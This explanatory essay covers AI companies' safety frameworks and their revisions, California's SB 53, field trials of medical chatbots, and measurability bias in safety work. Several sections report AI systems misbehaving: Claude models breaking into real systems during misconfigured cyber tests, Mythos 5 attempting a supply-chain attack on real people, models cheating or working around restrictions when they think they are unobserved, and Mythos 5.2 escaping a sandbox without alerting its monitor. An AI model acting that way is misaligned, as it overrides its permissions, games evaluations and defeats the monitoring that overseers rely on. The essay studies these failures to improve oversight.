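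In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls a complete halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants legislation to slow development. He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more powerful model to help build the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. As with the February revision, Anthropic is asking more of the industry than it is willing to do alone.

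### When revision is learning and when it is retreat

A company that discovers a safety test doesn't work should stop relying on it, even if its policy promises to run the test. This is learning, because the company is responding to new evidence about the risk or the safeguards. A company retreats when it drops a promise because keeping it would cost too much or put the company at a disadvantage.

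Anthropic's February revision was partly a response to new evidence and partly a retreat. The company had learned that its tests could not reliably place a model above or below a threshold. But that finding could also have justified a lower threshold or a wider safety margin, and Anthropic had applied the stricter safeguards when it was unsure. Anthropic also cited competitors' behaviour, which does not make its own model less dangerous. Weakening the policy for that reason is a retreat, although it could still be the right decision if a pause would give the lead to someone worse.

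Outsiders could judge revisions more easily if companies listed their changes. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven of the companies. Of the important changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to a less prominent or non-binding place. But the companies also added 173 commitments.

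Companies gave some explanation for eight of the revisions, but a reader relying on these explanations could not have identified 64% of the important changes. The explanations omitted about half of these changes and mentioned only the general subject of the rest, without making clear what had changed. The reader would have missed 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

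Google DeepMind once defined a threshold for AI research partly through the example of a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress. The revised version refers only to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates", but the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". Anthropic made 86 important changes in its February revision, and a reader could not have identified 58 of them from the company's account. Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every edit for five other revisions, but not for this one, which is the largest.

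Zhu's figures have some weaknesses. AI models did the first round of coding and all the independent checks, and Zhu, who designed the rules, settled the disagreements. The models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change, although the main pattern held when different models did the coding. The study also can't show intent, because people who write an announcement may be more excited about their new ideas than about the ones they dropped. The figures also include changes that a company made for good reasons, so not every weaker commitment is a retreat.

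To tell learning from retreat, an assessor would need a record of the circumstances as well as the edits:

| What to record | Suggests learning | Suggests retreat |
|---|---|---|
| How close current models were to the threshold | No model was near it | A model was about to cross it |
| What prompted the change | A test or safeguard had failed | A competitor's launch, or the cost of complying |
| What replaced the old commitment | Something that protects people at least as well | A weaker commitment, or none |
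| What safety staff advised | They asked for the change | They objected to it |
| Whether the company checked the results | It set a date for review and published the findings | It never returned to the question |

No single row would be conclusive. A company might sensibly fix a bad threshold just before a model crossed it, because people examine it most carefully then. The record would also have to date from the time of the decision, since a company can always find a respectable reason later. Most of this information is internal, so outsiders would need the company's cooperation or an auditor with access to its files.

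### When breaking a framework breaks the law

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, gives some of these promises legal force. Developers of the largest models must publish a framework and comply with it if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. If a company fails to follow its own framework, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

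This gives the state a remedy for broken promises, but companies can still rewrite them. A company that makes a material change must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Zhu points out that a justification explains why the framework changed but need not list what changed. A company that expects to miss a commitment could therefore weaken it first, justify the change by citing a need for flexibility, and stay within the law.

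The law may also reward vagueness. Suppose company C promises to give outside testers the final version of each model for 30 days before launch, while company D promises "appropriate" access. Both then give testers only ten days before launching. The attorney general has a simple case against C and hardly any case against D, although C made the better promise and treated its testers no worse. C's lawyers would probably advise it to switch to wording like D's.

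The strength of this incentive is uncertain. Even for the smallest company covered, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue, so a fine alone would rarely justify delaying a major model. Public proof that a company broke the law could do more damage. Companies also cannot leave out difficult subjects, because the law requires a framework to cover certain topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and cybersecurity. But they choose where to set the thresholds and how firmly to word their commitments.

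There is little evidence yet that the law has weakened frameworks. Before the law took effect, 78% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared with 72% afterwards. These figures come from only eight revisions that Zhu examined, three before and five after, all of which came with an explanation. Companies may also have adjusted their wording early because they knew the law was coming.

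Companies can also separate their legal obligations from their ambitions. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties and a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The February revision of the voluntary policy moved commitments on security audits into the compliance framework, which Zhu counts as a relocation because readers of the main policy could lose track of them. But the move may have made those commitments easier to enforce. The risk is that a company puts only what it is sure to achieve in the legally enforceable document and leaves the promises that would constrain it in the voluntary one.

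Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change to a commitment and state whether it became stronger or weaker. That would expose changes to commitments, but it would not stop companies from making vague ones. Lawmakers could address vagueness by setting some of the requirements themselves. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei wants to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Such a rule would resemble the pledge Anthropic dropped, except that it would also bind competitors and no company could revise it alone. Regulators would still have to determine whether a model had crossed a threshold, which Anthropic often could not do even with full access to its own models.

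## The conditions in which AI systems are used

Even if a company keeps all its safety promises, its tests may not resemble the conditions in which people use its models. These conditions are a model's deployment context. The table divides it into six parts and compares two invented uses of the same model for medical advice.

| Part of the context | A patient at home | A nurse on a hospital helpline |
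|---|---|---|
| Users | May not know which symptoms matter | Knows what to ask |
| Task | Decide whether to go to hospital | Check her own judgement |
| Length and pattern of use | Long conversations at night, perhaps for weeks | One short query per caller |
| Connected tools | Web search | Callers' medical records |
| Surrounding safeguards | The company's filters | A doctor who reviews doubtful cases |
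| Institution that relies on the output | None | A hospital that may employ fewer nurses because of it |

A change in any row could change who gets hurt without changing the model's test scores. The nurse's situation looks safer, but she may stop checking the advice if the hospital allows her only one minute per caller. A single fault could then affect thousands of callers who never chose to use the model.

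An AI system's effects also depend on the people around the user. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a field experiment that randomly gave patients access to a chatbot. The chatbot worked by changing what patients knew and what they asked their doctors for, and it had the most effect on doctors whose decisions had the most room to change.

### What a single question leaves out

Most safety evaluations grade a model's replies to single prompts that researchers wrote. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) criticizes these tests for ignoring how a conversation develops and treating all users as one "universal" user. It cites research in which models varied their refusals of dangerous requests depending on who seemed to be asking, and responded more toxically to African American English than to Standard American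 English. A test written in only one dialect would miss this difference in toxicity.

Like Weidinger and colleagues with their three levels of testing, they also stress that grading a model's outputs cannot measure its effects on people.

### The Oxford experiment on medical advice

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Nature Medicine, February 2026), Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues measured the difference between a model's score and its usefulness to people. Doctors wrote the study's scenarios (University of Oxford, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, 2026). One described a young man with a severe headache after a night out, and another a new mother who was constantly out of breath.

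The experiment involved 1,298 members of the public and ten medical conditions. The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group. The control group could use any method they would normally use at home, which was mainly Google, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). Everyone had to say what the condition might be and what to do next, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

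| Who answered | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | About 56% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | About 44% |
| Control group | Over 40% among people who used search tools | People using a model did no better |

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) provides the exact figures for conditions, and most of the rest comes from Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. Mahdi told Science News that search users' advantage in identifying conditions was statistically meaningful.

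A better model could hardly have helped people identify medical conditions, because the models alone already identified almost all of them. Accuracy was about 60 percentage points lower when people used the models. Mahdi's summary was that "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it".

His summary fits the choice of next step less well. Even with the full scenario, the models recommended the wrong step about 44% of the time, and adding a person raised the error rate by only about 12 more points. Both the models and the conversations therefore needed improvement. The next step also matters most for safety, since a patient who goes to hospital with the wrong diagnosis in mind will at least see a doctor.

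The conversations failed at several points. Participants often didn't know what information the model needed, and they tended to give it a little at a time. The models mixed good advice with bad, and participants struggled to tell which was which, with some ignoring a correct diagnosis.

Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two participants described the same kind of stroke to GPT-4o, and both mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly told that person to seek immediate help. The other reported a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room. Mahdi says nobody knows why the answers differed so much. But the second person seems to have left out the sudden onset, a classic warning sign that a doctor would probably have asked about.

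Doctors spend much of a consultation asking the patient questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a patient's first words and a well-formed medical question. It cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A benchmark that starts with a complete case description does not test whether an AI system can take that history.

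The experiment was limited because participants acted out invented illnesses. People with real symptoms might describe them better, or might panic and describe them worse. The models tested also date from 2024, and companies have replaced them several times since.

### Later trials

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could do better by asking the questions itself. Between June 2025 and April 2026, the team at Google randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with real symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot based on Gemini. One version left users to decide what to mention, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed users before giving a final list of possible diagnoses.

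Clinicians compared the chatbot's suggestions in 517 cases with the diagnosis that the participant later reported receiving from a health-care provider. They counted the chatbot as correct if its top five suggestions included that diagnosis. The interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate than the ordinary version. The versions differed in their instructions, so nobody could have used a score for the underlying model to predict which version would work best.

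This result supports the Oxford team's explanation, but it doesn't show that interviewing solves the problem. Breda and colleagues graded the chatbot's list, whereas the Oxford team graded what people concluded. A user could receive a correct list and still stay at home. Only 1,228 participants, about 9%, reported a diagnosis, and some may have misremembered it.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) had a similar design and was offered to 5,960 American adults. Clinicians rated conversations with structured chatbots as more comprehensive than those with a minimally instructed one, and about equally safe. Users of the structured versions more often felt prepared for their appointment. They took the survey immediately after the conversation, so it could not measure whether the appointment went better.

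Tests can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. An earlier study reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. The researchers made the system choose one of four letters and did not allow it to ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tried different formats on other models. In one asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

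However, free text didn't always help. When the team used the earlier study's four emergency cases, six models underestimated the urgency in 17% of answers with the original format and in 50% with free text. All the free-text errors were recommendations to get care the same day, which counted as less than an emergency on the scoring scale. Many answers also told the patient to go to hospital if some further sign was present, and a test with only one question cannot measure what happens after the patient checks. Even so, waiting until later the same day could be fatal in a severe asthma attack.

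None of these later studies repeats the Oxford comparison with current models, so the size of the gap today is uncertain. Tests may overstate or understate failures, because their format can cause failures that wouldn't occur in real use or hide ones that would.

### Harms over many conversations

Some people talk to a chatbot every day for months. Ibrahim and colleagues describe how harm can build up even when each reply would pass a safety test. For example, it is harmless for a companion chatbot to tell a lonely user once that it enjoys his company, but if it tells him every night, he might stop calling his friends. Other behaviour appears only late in a conversation. In research that Ibrahim and colleagues cite, models were more likely to express emotions or a personal relationship as a conversation went on.

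Repeated use also exposes people to more ordinary failures. If one reply in 1,000 were harmful, and failures were independent, a person who read 1,000 replies would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply. Real failures are probably less evenly spread. A distressed user is likely to ask more of the questions that a model handles badly, so a few people could receive many harmful replies even if the average rate is low.

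The evidence about self-harm is a mixture of allegations and findings. Ibrahim and colleagues write that many cases of interaction harms have now been documented, and cite lawsuits against major developers, a US Federal Trade Commission inquiry into companion chatbots, and a Senate hearing. These examples show that families and officials take the problem seriously, but do not establish that a chatbot caused a particular death. For instance, Adam Raine's family alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards over time, which is not an established finding, although the chat records in such a case can be strong evidence of what the system wrote.

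OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 1.2 million people, show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This measures how many such people use ChatGPT, not how it affects them. Many would have been suicidal anyway, and the conversation may have helped some of them. If chatbot replies led one in every 100,000 of these people to harm themselves, that would be 12 people a week, and an ordinary user survey would almost certainly miss them. Replies that saved 12 people a week would be equally hard to detect.

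Cause and effect are similarly hard to separate in emotional reliance on chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues describe work that analyzed millions of ChatGPT conversations and repeatedly surveyed users about their emotional well-being. This is much better than grading replies, because it also examines the user. But if heavy users turned out to be lonelier, that alone wouldn't show whether chatbot use had caused their loneliness or resulted from it.

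Experiments can separate these explanations, at least for milder effects. A company introducing a new safeguard could first give it to a random half of consenting users, then compare how the two groups are doing some weeks later. Once an experiment links a certain pattern of replies to dependence, evaluators can look for that pattern with an automated test. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest working in this order, starting with effects on people and deriving the test from them.

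### Use inside the company before release

A developer's own staff and systems usually use a new model first, often with more access and fewer safeguards than the public will have. In this setting, the tools connected to a model can matter more than the words it produces. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that, long before release, a misaligned model could run unauthorized copies of itself inside a company or try to corrupt its successor.

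Apollo, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the incident arose much earlier in development. It wants outside evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in this proposal because it has been moving towards that role itself, but its point about timing is still sound.

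A test can become a deployment by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four happened during cybersecurity evaluations from the same outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the test environment to the open internet. The models were also running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, which is standard in such tests.

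The models' actions were break-ins because a misconfigured network connected them to real targets. The same actions would have counted as a test result in a sealed simulation. An evaluation score would not have included the chance of such a misconfiguration. The models' behaviour also mattered, since a more cautious model might have noticed that the targets were real and stopped.

Anthropic's search for these incidents shows that a company can easily overlook its own records. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While preparing material for METR, staff came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious. Outsiders could not have begun such a search without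 the company's help.

### Models that suspect a test

Researchers could make tests resemble real use more closely, but models increasingly notice when they are being tested. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in one of its pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it might be under evaluation.

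*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of evaluations to nearly the level of American models within months.

The 96% figure measures suspicion, which would not harm the test if the model behaved the same way regardless. Evaluators need to know how much suspicion changes behaviour, and in which direction. Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2 come closer to measuring this. In 43% of transcripts, signals inside the model linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. The LessWrong contributor cheema, who reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse.

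The available evidence points both ways:

| Who tested it | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A LessWrong contributor | Fable 5.2 with and without a line stating that it was in a benchmark | It took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs with the line and 34% without |
| Two OpenAI researchers | Six models in safety tests and in comparable real use | All six did worse in the tests |
| AISI researchers | Mythos 5 in simulated repeats of a real incident | It often attacked people after reasoning, without good grounds, that they were simulated |

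In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Fable 5.2 cheated almost five times as often without a line mentioning a benchmark as with it. The older Fable 5.1 barely changed, cheating in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. The Fable 5.2 result is the most worrying for anyone who relies on test scores, but peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and used one artificial task.

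*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) offers an explanation for the second result. The study used long tasks in which a model meets a warning or a restriction and has to decide what to do. Telling the models what the evaluation was for made a significant difference, while telling them only that they were in an evaluation did not. The effect reversed if the stated purpose was wrong. For example, a model that thinks the test is about persistence might work around a restriction that it would respect in ordinary use. This could also explain part of peralice's result, since the added line described the benchmark to the model as a measure of behaviour.

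The third result comes from an incident in July 2026. During an AISI cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that it frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it believes the situation is simulated.

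A model's suspicion that it is being tested can improve or worsen its behaviour, depending on the model and the task, so evaluators can't account for it by adding a safety margin to every score. A developer can instead compare test results with records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, but this requires access to the records.

### Military use

Developers sometimes lack information about how their models are used. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A military customer may run a model on a classified network, where the developer cannot read the conversations and most of its employees have no clearance to learn the results. A contractor may also build the model into its own software, so that the developer deals with the contractor rather than with the military, whose officers use the model.

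Suppose such a model summarises intelligence reports, and an officer uses the summary to help choose a target. Whether an error in the summary kills someone depends on how much time the officer has to check the original reports, whether a second person has to agree, and whether an enemy has planted false information in the reports. Researchers could learn little about any of this from the failure rate in public chats. If the strike went wrong, the developer might learn of its model's part in it from the news, or might never learn of it.

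A developer can forbid certain uses in its contract, but it then has to rely largely on the customer to report breaches. Armed forces have good reasons to keep their logs secret, so publishing them is unrealistic. An inspector with clearance could examine the logs and tell the developer about faults in the model without revealing the operation, but the public would still have to rely on the inspector's independence.

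### Who holds the evidence about use

Information about real use exists in several forms, and each leaves out something that another could supply.

| Source | What it captures | What it misses | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | What people ask and what the model replies | What people do afterwards | The developer, or a customer that runs the model itself |
| Records of AI agents' actions | Commands, files and websites | Actions that a monitor fails to recognise as harmful | The developer or customer |
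| Incident databases | Cases that become public | Unreported harm and the number of users | Non-profits and public bodies |
| Field trials | What people understand, decide or feel | Rare harms and the newest models | Universities, and companies with popular apps |

Logs are the richest source of information about how AI systems are used. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that they contain behaviour no laboratory could reproduce, and enough of it to reveal rare events. But logs are often proprietary and full of private information, so outside researchers mostly use older public collections such as WildChat.

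Some conversations can be shared despite privacy concerns. Breda and colleagues asked participants for consent, removed identifying details and are releasing the conversations to qualified researchers. They are withholding the raw data from wearable devices because they could not fully anonymise some of it. A developer could recruit a similar panel of volunteers for an ordinary chatbot, although volunteers may have fewer of the conversations that matter most.

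Companies have too many logs for people to read, so they use other AI models to search them, but this monitoring is becoming harder. In one AISI experiment, models tried to get out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技.

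The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes happened in about 16% of all runs. AISI had also switched off its safeguards. Even so, a company would need to know how often its monitor misses things before it could be reassured by finding nothing alarming in its logs. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), by the AISI team, concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

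Incident databases are open to everyone, but they depend heavily on press coverage. They are useful for discovering kinds of harm that nobody had thought to test for, but unreliable for comparing companies. If a database lists 50 incidents for a service with a billion users and five for a service with a million, the smaller service has 100 times as many listed incidents per user, though the counts alone would make it look safer. A case is also more likely to appear if it involves a lawsuit or a famous victim, while someone who becomes ill after following a chatbot's bad medical advice may never connect the two.

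Field trials come closest to measuring outcomes, but they take time. The Oxford team tested models from 2024 and published in 2026. Trials will remain useful if researchers treat them as tests of a way of using AI, such as letting a worried person lead the conversation, and repeat the important ones when models change. Some organizations can also run large trials more easily than others. Google could recruit thousands of people through its own health apps, whereas a university has to find its participants and often pay them. But a company can decide not to study a question whose answer might embarrass it.

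### Can developers foresee every use?

Developers of general-purpose models can fairly object that they cannot foresee every use. Combining ten kinds of user with 20 tasks, five sets of tools and three lengths of conversation gives 3,000 contexts. Running an experiment the size of Oxford's in each context would require almost four million participants. By the time the analysis was finished, the models would be obsolete and users would have found new contexts.

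But the objection applies mainly to unusual uses, and the most common ones are predictable. ChatGPT receives more than 40 million health-care questions a day, according to Science News. A company that gets that many questions on one subject can afford to test how people act on the answers. It could rank other contexts for testing by the number of people involved and the worst plausible harm. Cases involving suicidal users, or agents with access to important computer systems, would then rank near the top.

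For the remaining conditions, noticing problems early matters more than predicting them. A developer may not predict that teenagers will use a homework assistant as a therapist, but it can look for unexpected uses in its logs after release and respond to them. As the logs accumulate, the developer has less excuse for being surprised by such uses.

Businesses that build on a model have to measure some of the conditions of use themselves, because they know things the developer cannot. A hospital that uses a model for its helpline knows how long its nurses have for each caller, while the developer knows which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. Each needs the other's information to assess the helpline properly, so a contract could require them to share it and to report incidents to each other.

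The objection is strongest for models that anyone can download, because the developer sees no logs and cannot withdraw the model once a dangerous use appears. This is a reason to be more cautious before releasing them. A developer that keeps control of its model can start with a small group of known users and expand access as it learns what they do. Anthropic does this in part by requiring organisations to apply for Mythos.

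## Why measurable factors attract more attention

Measurability bias is the tendency to give a factor more weight because it is easy to measure, regardless of its importance. A developer can run a medical benchmark on a new model without recruiting anyone, while the Oxford team needed 1,298 participants to test whether people make better decisions with a model's help. Such differences in effort may lead companies, regulators and scorecard makers to focus on what is easy to count.

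The argument that this bias makes AI systems less safe has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some factors that affect safety are much cheaper to measure than others.
2. Attention and rewards go to measured results.
3. The people who work on safety have limited time and money.
4. The factors that are easiest to measure are not always the most important.
5. Important factors that are hard to measure therefore get less effort than they should.

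### Testing the premises

Some factors are harder to measure than others, but that difficulty can change. Workplace injuries are easy to compare in the United States because OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, has a standard rate for them. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) defines this rate as the number of recordable injuries and illnesses a year for every 100 full-time employees. Somebody had to decide what counted as recordable and make employers keep the records. A factor that looks unmeasurable today may only lack similar definitions and records, and it will continue to lack them if nobody asks for the figure.

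*Does Counting Change What Counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments in which more than 23,000 participants made managerial, policy and consumer choices that involved trade-offs. Participants tended to give more weight to the considerations that came with numbers. Chicago Booth's *To sway someone's decision, use numbers* gives the example of a patient with terminal cancer deciding whether to have treatment. A doctor can easily put a number on life expectancy but not on quality of life, so the patient may give quality of life too little weight.

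Vivid stories also attract attention, as the Adam Raine lawsuit did among the AI Safety Index's reviewers. Developers have reasons for silence unrelated to the difficulty of measurement, such as embarrassment and politics. Measurability bias is therefore most plausible for factors that have not been measured and have no known victim, such as engineers' reluctance to report a fault that has not yet hurt anyone.

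The premise that effort is limited is strongest over short periods. In the last two weeks before a launch, time spent on one test can't be spent on another. Over a year, a company can hire people or move them from other teams, as Anthropic has done. Good results on a measured task might also help a safety team argue for a larger budget.

One objection to the fourth premise is that people make the effort to measure what they consider important. AI companies do pay for difficult tests of whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. But rare disasters are hard to count however much people care about them. In 2004, the manager responsible for preventing major accidents at BP's Texas City refinery warned colleagues that such accidents were easy to ignore because they were infrequent. Rarity weakens the link between importance and ease of measurement enough for the argument,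 which doesn't require the two to be unrelated.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion may not follow. Many people do careful work that nobody measures because they enjoy it or think it matters. Whether rewards for measured work displace this effort depends on how the two kinds of work are related, which economists have modeled.

### The multitask model

Economists used to study incentives mainly with models of a worker who had one task. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled a worker with several. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. Supporters of such pay expect the teacher to work harder, while critics expect her to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing and concentrate on the basic skills in the test.

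The model makes these assumptions:

- The employer cares about all the tasks but can base pay only on measured results, which depend on the worker's effort and on chance.
- Pay consists of a fixed amount plus a bonus proportional to the measured result.
- The worker dislikes risk and chooses the effort that is best for herself, taking into account both the pay and how tiring the work is.
- She will willingly do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and she doesn't mind how the employer divides it between tasks.
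- In the simplest version, effort is interchangeable, so an extra hour is equally tiring whichever task she spends it on.

Suppose an employee has two tasks and her employer can measure only one. If the employer pays a bonus for the measured task, she spends all her time on it, because time spent on the other earns her nothing. Without a bonus, she does less work in total but divides it as the employer asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a builder renovating a house. The owner can easily check whether he finishes on time, but not whether he pays attention to detail. They prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured work, the best contract pays a fixed fee and no bonus for punctuality.

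They also derive the best bonus for less extreme cases, in which the worker does some of both tasks:

bonus = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ is the employer's gain from a little more measured work, and B₂ is the gain from a little more unmeasured work. The C terms describe how the strain of each task grows as the worker does more of either. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work she gives up for each extra unit of measured work. The numerator is therefore the value of the extra measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. The denominator reduces the bonus as the worker's dislike of risk (r) or the random error in the measure (σ²) increases.

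If each extra unit of measured work displaces half a unit of unmeasured work, and unmeasured work is worth twice as much per unit, the numerator is zero and the employer should pay no bonus. If the measured work makes the other task easier, C₁₂ is negative and the case for a bonus is stronger.

Some business practices fit the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their restaurant's sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. A large bonus might lead a manager to neglect the restaurant's long-term value, which belongs to the company. A franchisee has more reason to protect that value. But companies could have other reasons for paying the two groups differently.

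The model applies most directly to pay inside a company. It extends to scorecards by analogy, with the public as the employer, an AI company as the worker and a good grade as the bonus. The analogy is weakest where the model assumes that workers will do some unmeasured work willingly, because a company under commercial pressure may do very little unmeasured safety work unless it is forced to. The model also assumes that the employer wants the best balance of tasks. If executives care only about the launch date, measurability bias is not the main problem.

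### Ten units of effort

Suppose a safety team divides ten units of effort between improving a model's score on a public benchmark and investigating warnings from staff. Nobody measures the investigations. Suppose also that safety equals the two efforts multiplied together, so the company needs both.

| Situation | Measured task | Unmeasured task | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team splits its effort evenly | 5 | 5 | 25 |
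| The company rewards the benchmark score | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| The reward outweighs everything else | 10 | 0 | 0 |

With the moderate reward, the team puts 60% more effort into the benchmark and safety falls by 36%. Anyone who saw only the benchmark would think the company had become safer. In the simplest version of the model, any bonus produces the result in the last row. The middle row is more realistic if team members care about the warnings for their own reasons.

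The same reward can also help if the team starts with too little benchmark work. If the team had been spending two units on the benchmark and eight on investigations, safety would have been 16, and a reward that moved the team to an even split would raise safety to 25. The formula also supports a reward in this case, because an extra unit of benchmark work adds eight to safety and displaces investigations worth only two. Once the split is even, an extra unit on either task adds the same amount, so there is no reason for a bonus.

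A reward may also persuade people to work harder. If the team put 80% of its effort into the benchmark, it would need 12.5 units of effort in total to get back to a safety level of 25. A reward that increased total effort by more than a quarter would therefore be worthwhile despite the uneven split. If the team stopped investigating, extra benchmark work would not help, however much it did.

Sometimes the measured task contributes to the unmeasured one. For instance, benchmark failures might show investigators where to look. If every four units of benchmark work also contributed as much as one unit of investigation, the split of eight and two would give 8 × (2 + 2) = 32, slightly better than the 31.25 from an even split.

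Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving measured and unmeasured tasks to different people where possible. One group could spend five units on the benchmark and receive a bonus, while another spends five on investigations for a fixed salary. This works for investigations but would not for speaking up about problems, which every engineer has to do alongside other work. A company that pays its engineers for speed could still discourage them from speaking up.

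Neglect is especially harmful in this example because the two efforts are multiplied. If safety were their sum, every split would give ten. Some real safeguards can replace each other, since a filter that caught every unsafe answer would make up for a poor model. Rewarding measured work does the most damage when the unmeasured work is essential and nothing else can replace it.

### How Goodhart's law differs

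Goodhart's law is usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the multitask problem, which is easily confused with it, the measure can remain accurate. A teacher who drops creative writing to drill arithmetic may really improve her pupils' arithmetic, but their writing suffers because the test leaves it out.

Goodhart's law describes cases where a score improves but the skill it was meant to represent does not. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating. Her pupils' scores no longer showed what they knew. Similarly, an AI company could train a model on the questions in a safety benchmark. The model might then answer those questions safely but fail on similar ones.

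The two problems need different remedies. Testing with new, secret questions would expose the AI company that trained on the old ones. It would not help when a team ignores staff warnings because it is busy with the benchmark, and the team might spend even more time on a better benchmark. A company can have both problems at once, and it can also misread an accurate number.

### The Texas City refinery

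BP's oil refinery at Texas City, Texas, had a good record on personal safety, which concerns accidents, such as falls, that usually hurt one worker at a time. But it had a serious problem with process safety, which concerns the leaks, equipment failures, fires and explosions that can kill many people at once. Before 2005, BP mainly used injury rates to judge process safety at its American refineries.

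In July 2004 the refinery's managers told BP's head of refining that they had achieved their "best ever" injury rate. Three workers died there that year, but BP's formula counted a death the same as any other recordable injury. Meanwhile, releases of dangerous substances from equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. By August 2004, the refinery accounted for more than 90% of BP's refining losses from process accidents that year.

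The refinery also kept a list of fixes meant to prevent major accidents. It completed 95% of them in 2002, but only 79% in 2004, when the target was 90%. The manager in charge of process safety said the rate had fallen since 2003, when BP removed it from the bonus formula.

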